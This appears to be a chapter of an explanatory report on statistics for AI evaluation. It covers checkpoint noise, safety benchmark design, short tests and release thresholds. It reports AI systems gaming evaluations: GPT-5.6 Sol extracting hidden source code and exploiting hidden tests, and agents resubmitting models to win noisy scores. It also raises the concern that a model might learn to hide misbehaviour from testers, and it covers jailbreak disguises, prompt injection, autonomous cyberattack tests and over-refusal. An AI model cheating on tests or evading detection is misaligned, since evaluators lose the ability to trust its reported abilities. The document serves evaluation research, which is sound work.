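If developers diagnose and test a model on the same items, the training examples may be close copies of the test questions. The new model can then answer those questions without having improved on others like them. Developers should therefore test both the old and new models on the same new items, as in the EvalTree experiments. If they tested only the new model on those items, regression to the mean would raise a weak group's score even without training.

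EvalTree splits a benchmark's items at random, so two versions of one question could end up on opposite sides of the split. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that reads text in images, describes a stricter method in which the developers reserve whole groups of related source material for validation and exclude them, and anything derived from them, from the diagnosis, the generated data and the training. *From Evaluation to Evolution* adds another safeguard by giving the data generator only category labels, quotas and general notes, never the failed items.

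A model can improve on fresh items from the same benchmark just by learning the benchmark's style. The EvalTree experiments used 128 examples, which is very few for learning mathematics, so part of the gain may come from better-formatted answers. CRAFT's test is more convincing on this point because its diagnosis used long answers, while the final benchmarks used formats such as multiple choice, classification and numerical answers. Learning to write long answers that satisfy a rubric would help little on those benchmarks.

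A model can also learn to apply a correction too broadly. If it often fails to convert units and every new training example requires a conversion, it may start converting units that were already right. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) addresses this by also generating examples where the correction should not apply.

Finally, a gain in one category may come with a loss in another. CRAFT's one-point lead over Random for Qwen3-8B in finance hides large differences in both directions:

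| Finance benchmark | What it tests | Random | CRAFT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA-SA | Sentiment | 71.8 | 82.1 | +10.3 |
| FOMC | Monetary-policy stance | 52.1 | 59.9 | +7.8 |
| MLESG | Environmental and social topics | 38.0 | 44.0 | +6.0 |
| ConvFinQA | Calculations over several turns | 32.3 | 35.1 | +2.8 |
| FinanceBench | Questions about company filings | 21.8 | 12.7 | −9.1 |
| TAT-QA | Calculations from tables and text | 48.8 | 36.5 | −12.3 |

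A company that wants a model to answer questions about filings should prefer the one trained on random data. CRAFT has the higher average because half of the benchmarks are classification tasks.

Xiaomi's developers test for this kind of damage by checking whether each new model has become worse outside the patterns they targeted. The EvalTree and CRAFT papers report results only for the subject being trained, so their results would not show whether a finance model had become worse at programming.

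### Choosing checkpoints and data mixtures

Developers also use sub-scores to choose between versions of a model. They save copies called checkpoints during training and may release the one with the best scores. Before a large training run, they may train small models on different data mixtures, such as more code or more scientific text, and pick the mixture whose model scores best. Both choices are unreliable if scores vary as much from one checkpoint to the next as they do between the options.

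Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, measured these changes for a 13-billion-parameter model. Over the last fifth of training, the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.6 points between checkpoints. Across eight categories, the standard deviation ranged from 0.5 points in mathematical reasoning to 2.9 in multiple-choice questions. Answers to many individual items kept switching between right and wrong. Larger models were not consistently steadier than smaller ones.

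The overall score varies about as much as it would if the categories rose and fell independently, so a checkpoint with an unusually good multiple-choice score is probably not much better at anything else. If all the variation were noise, choosing the best of 20 checkpoints by multiple-choice score would overstate that checkpoint's true multiple-choice score by about 5.4 points on average, while choosing by overall score would overstate its true overall score by only about 1.1 points.

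In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared 25 models trained on different collections of text. They divided the gap between the best and worst models' scores by the standard deviation of scores across late checkpoints, after scaling both by the average score. They also measured how often models with 150 million parameters ranked two collections in the same order as models with 1 billion.

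| Benchmark | Gap between models / checkpoint noise | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 68% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 83% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 74% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 68% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 46% |

Even if 25 models were equally good, their best and worst scores would typically be about four standard deviations apart by chance. The ratio of 1.2 for GSM8K is therefore no evidence that the collections differ, and the small models predicted the order no better than a coin toss. A high ratio doesn't guarantee a good prediction, as TriviaQA shows, but the ratio and prediction accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks.

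GSM8K is a poor guide here because models this small can solve almost none of its problems. Heineman and colleagues got better results by measuring the probability a model gave to the correct answer, even when it answered wrongly. The ratio for GSM8K rose to 7.0, and the small models' scores then put 77% of pairs in the correct order.

Some categories guide training better than the total score does. A set of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than all 57 together and predicted the order of the larger models 2.6 percentage points more often. Heineman and colleagues suggest that faulty questions make some subjects noisy. They found that 10 of the 20 subjects with the most label errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios, but this is weak evidence, since about seven would overlap by chance.

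Confidence intervals based on the number of items don't include this noise. A benchmark with thousands of items can have a narrow interval even though its score moves noticeably between checkpoints. Repeating the training with a different random start would measure the noise more directly, but it is expensive. In tests with billion-parameter models, Heineman and colleagues found that the variation between late checkpoints was a good substitute, with a correlation of about 0.9 across benchmarks.

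Averaging scores over several checkpoints is an easy way to make comparisons more reliable. Suppose two data mixtures give multiple-choice scores of 52% and 50%, and each score has the 2.9-point standard deviation from the 13-billion-parameter model. The difference then has a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so the two-point lead is weak evidence that the first mixture is better. Averaging the last five checkpoints of each model would reduce this standard deviation to 1.8 points if their fluctuations were independent. When Heineman and colleagues averaged checkpoint scores for both small and large models, the share of pairs ranked in the same order at both sizes on a 30-task average rose from 68.9% to 71.3%.

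## What do fine-grained results add to alignment and safety work?

Averages often summarize safety poorly because one severe failure can do more harm than many mild ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, measure safety partly with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model holds test conversations with another. A judge model then rates each conversation from 1 to 10. In tests with disguised harmful requests, 1 means a clear refusal, 2 to 4 means a refusal that includes some vague help, and 8 to 10 means concrete, usable help.

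Suppose two models have 100 such conversations each. The first refuses clearly in 99 and gives full instructions in one, so its average is 1.09. The second refuses clearly in 90 and gives a little vague help in ten, so its average is 1.10. The first model looks slightly safer, although only it gave usable instructions. Counting the conversations rated 8 or higher would show this.

People who want to misuse a model can also try more than once. The AAIMES Network wants evaluators to make clear whether a result describes a single attempt or a user who asks for the same thing in hundreds of different ways. If 1% of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

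Averages work better for failures that are common and mild. If a model flatters its users, the harm builds up over many conversations, so the average rate of flattery is a reasonable measure of that harm.

### Four ways to divide safety results

The most familiar division is by hazard, the subject of a request, such as weapons or self-harm. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes three benchmarks that divide results this way. The last column of the table gives the highest failure rate still plausible after a perfect score in an average-sized category.

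| Benchmark | Hazard categories | Items | Items per category | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 5 | 100 | 20 | 14% |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 314 | 5,694 | 18 | 15% |
| SafetyBench | 7 | 11,435 | 1,634 | 0.2% |

AIR-Bench has more than fifty times as many items as SimpleSafetyTests, but its hazard scores are no more precise. SafetyBench has precise scores, but its questions are multiple choice, so it is a better test of whether a model recognises a safe answer than of what the model would do.

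A second way to divide results is by behaviour, meaning what the model does wrong. Chen and colleagues study ten behaviours, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and revealing private information. One behaviour can have several causes. A model that lies under pressure and a model that obeys an instruction to lie are both deceptive, but training that fixes one may not fix the other.

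Evaluators can also split results by severity, as in Petri's ratings, or by type of request. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, so evaluators need a separate score for harmless requests, and preferably another for dual-use requests, which could serve good or bad purposes. For harmful requests, they can also split results by how the request is disguised. The jailbreak tests in Chen and colleagues' study use three disguises: a string of text added to the end, a role-play, and a rewording.

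### How cheating changed a measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes the hardest decision is how to score a single run. In June 2026 the research nonprofit METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

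METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
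|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while either of the other figures would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

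Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model finishes a task within the rules. This is the best of the three figures for someone who wants to use the model for honest work, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed without one. Counting cheating as success credits the model with tasks it may be unable to do. Discarding the runs that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

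Readers can compare different ways of scoring cheating only if the evaluator records cheating for each run. Suppose a model attempts a ten-hour task four times. It solves the task honestly once, cheats successfully twice, and fails once without cheating. Its score is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 75% if cheating counts as success. Someone who sees only the 25% can't work out the other two scores. A table that scores each run as one or zero wouldn't help, because the cheating runs and the honest failure would all be zeros. The table needs a separate label for cheating, and outsiders need the transcripts to check that label.

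METR still had to judge whether the model had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It concluded that the model had not, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

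The cheating is itself a safety result, but a lower rate would not necessarily be better. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less in tests, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. The rate alone can't show whether a model is more honest or better at hiding its misbehaviour, and METR thinks that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

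### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks without human help. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

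The 95% Wilson interval is 11–60% for the first checkpoint and 31–83% for the second. All the attempts involve the same task, so there are no pairs of items to compare, and Fisher's exact test is suitable. Given nine successes in 20 attempts, the test assumes that the checkpoints are equally good, so any nine attempts are equally likely to be the successful ones. The second checkpoint would then get six or more of the nine successes in 18.5% of cases. Doubling this to allow for an equally large difference in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.37.

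Successes doubled from three with the first checkpoint to six with the second, but this is not strong evidence of improvement. The second would have needed nine successes in ten attempts for the difference to be significant. AISI would need roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

There is still some evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. If all true success rates were equally likely beforehand, the newer checkpoint has about a 90% chance of having the higher rate. It also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint never did. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, an exact test that combines both simulations gives a p-value of about 0.07. Comparing the number of steps completed in each run could help further, because knowing that a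 run reached step 31 is more informative than knowing only that it failed.

A single genuine success shows that the model can complete the attack, so the first three successes had already established this. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access. The simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

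Detailed records also show why the first checkpoint failed earlier on Cooling Tower, a simulation about operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary computing parts of the simulation, so we can't infer much from this failure about its skill at attacking industrial equipment.

AISI's estimates for longer tasks are also based on small samples. Its set of narrower cyber tasks has only six that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A perfect score on six items is compatible with a true sub-score of 61%, and AISI acknowledges that a larger sample might include long tasks that are harder for models.

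### Using behaviour scores to repair a model

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported an experiment in which AI agents repaired other models using scores for individual behaviours. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each of ten behaviours for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a small model for about half an hour, and get back the model's scores on three to five benchmarks for that behaviour. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

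The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieves:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A rise from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls sharply if one share is much lower than the others. For shares of 80%, 80% and 10%, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is only 40%. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the overall score is zero.

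The separate scores helped to explain what was holding the agents back on sycophancy. When they could use only ordinary training on example answers, they closed 37% to 41% of the gap on a benchmark about feedback, but less than 2% on one based on personal conflicts. With a free choice of training method, they closed 68% and 33%. The choice of examples had mattered much less than the method. (This comes from one run per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

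Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For every behaviour, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also generally improved behaviour in Petri conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

A higher score on a single benchmark is weak evidence that training has fixed the behaviour the benchmark is supposed to measure. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the best method closed 71% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and lowered the score on the other (−12%). In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks they hadn't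 seen was close to zero.

The agents also outscored 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method. The comparison favours the agents because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy results, which inflates it. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance.

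### Checks for side effects

Training a model to be safer can make it less useful, so Chen and colleagues also tested general knowledge (300 items), mathematics (200 items) and instruction-following (200 items). They rejected a method only if the new model's 95% interval on at least one of these tests lay entirely below the old model's.

This check is too weak to detect moderate damage. Instruction-following got worse under the reported method for each of the ten behaviours, and for five it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. All ten methods still passed, because the intervals separated only if the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that the model's abilities are unchanged.

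The same data could have revealed more. For a model that starts at 70%, an ordinary test of the difference between two scores would flag drops above about 9 points, and a paired test would usually detect smaller ones. The consistent decline across behaviours is also informative. If training had no effect on instruction-following, ten independent results would all move in the same direction only about once in 500 times. The ten results aren't fully independent, since some behaviours share a starting model, but the decline is still hard to attribute to chance.

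A stricter developer could require evidence that a method does *not* cause a drop of more than, say, 3 points. For a score near 70%, an 80% chance of confirming this for a harmless method would require about 2,900 items, or fewer with pairing. The 200-item test takes much less compute, which matters when agents submit hundreds of methods, but the finalists should get a larger test.

Refusals were the main side effect in two longer experiments, where agents worked on ten kinds of safety failure at once in larger models. In the first experiment, the top model scored 48 but refused too many harmless requests, and the best model that passed every check scored only 22. In the second, the winner passed the refusal check by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. Since it was picked from over 200 submissions, it should be retested for refusals on new conversations.

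Chen and colleagues don't claim that this approach works for every alignment problem. It only works on failures that benchmarks can measure, and the checks covered only a few abilities. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks that are hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. More detailed scores can't prevent this if no test measures the errors.

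### What a shortened safety benchmark loses

Running every safety benchmark in full is expensive, and many items tell evaluators little about which model is safer. Spagliardi and colleagues shorten benchmarks with item response theory, the method that gives each model an ability and each item a difficulty and a discrimination. Here "ability" means a general tendency to respond safely. After estimating the item values from earlier models, they test a new one as follows:

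1. Start with a middling estimate of the model's ability.
2. Choose the item that should provide the most information about a model of that ability.
3. Record whether the response is safe and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the test reaches its planned length.

The information from an item is

discrimination² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the model's estimated chance of responding safely. An item with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit of information if P is 50%, but only 0.19 if P is 95%. The method therefore favours items that separate models sharply and whose outcome is hard to predict.

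To check the results, Spagliardi and colleagues repeatedly set aside ten models and compared their ranking on the short test with their ranking on the full benchmark. The table shows how many items the short test needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.9, and the correlation for the same number of randomly chosen items.

| Benchmark | All items | Items needed | Correlation with random items |
|---|---|---|---|
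| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.97 |

The saving on AIR-Bench is 99.9%. On HarmBench, random items did just as well, and on SafetyBench about 560 random items were enough.

The short test's six AIR-Bench items can cover at most six of the 314 risk categories, so it provides no direct evidence about the rest. The test is based on the assumption that one number describes a model's safety, but Spagliardi and colleagues recognise that a model may do well on some hazards and badly on others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three separate factors in safety benchmarks, which is another reason to doubt the assumption.

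The method also loses information about severity because it counts any response below the judge's top safety grade as unsafe. A slightly careless answer therefore affects the estimate as much as complete instructions for a weapon.

The choice of items creates another blind spot. Spagliardi and colleagues also made fixed short tests, the same for every model, from which they dropped items on which the earlier models all behaved alike. If every earlier model refused a certain request, that item doesn't help rank them. But a new model that complied with the request would be unusually dangerous, and the short test could not detect it.

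A short test is therefore useful for frequent checks, such as comparing checkpoints during training, but not for approving a model on each hazard separately. Even the full AIR-Bench is small for that purpose, with fewer than the 6,280 items it would need to have 20 per category. Evaluators could use the money saved on routine checks to write more items for the most serious hazards.

### Small counts in a release decision

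A developer deciding whether to release a model can err by releasing a dangerous one or holding back a safe one. Suppose a benchmark has 20 items for each hazard and the developer tolerates a failure rate of up to 5%. The table compares three rules for a hazard with an unacceptable failure rate of 15% and one with an acceptable rate of 2%.

| Failures needed to hold the release | Chance of catching the 15% hazard | Chance of wrongly flagging the 2% hazard |
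|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 33% |
| 2 | 82% | 6% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.7% |

Waiting for statistical proof of danger means using the last rule, because with 20 items a 95% Wilson interval lies entirely above 5% only if there are three or more failures. This rule misses the dangerous hazard 40% of the time. Twenty items are also too few to prove safety, since ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes at least 59 items without a failure.

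The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If releasing a dangerous model would do 50 times as much damage as delaying a safe one, a delay is justified whenever the chance of danger is above about 2%. By this reasoning, severe hazards justify acting on evidence that would be too weak to publish as a finding.

But precaution has drawbacks. With 20 hazards that all have an acceptable rate of 2%, the strictest rule would wrongly flag six or seven. If false alarms are this common, staff may ignore them, or developers may train the model to refuse harmless requests just to pass. Delays can also deprive people of protection. AISI points out that AI can help defenders as well as attackers, for example by finding security flaws before criminals do.

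A low threshold is more practical if a failure leads to an investigation instead of an automatic ban. Evaluators can read the transcript first, since one response with working instructions for a weapon is serious regardless of the failure rate. If the failure looks minor or ambiguous, they can test the same hazard on many new items, as in the two-stage plan for finding weak categories.

Further testing is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. The interval for the first Mythos Preview checkpoint is 11–60%. Even at 11%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have about a 69% chance of completing the simulated attack, so a developer who considers that ability dangerous needs safeguards at either end of the interval. By contrast, one failure in 20 gives an interval of 1–24%, which includes both acceptable and unacceptable rates under a 5% limit, so the developer should test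 more items before deciding.
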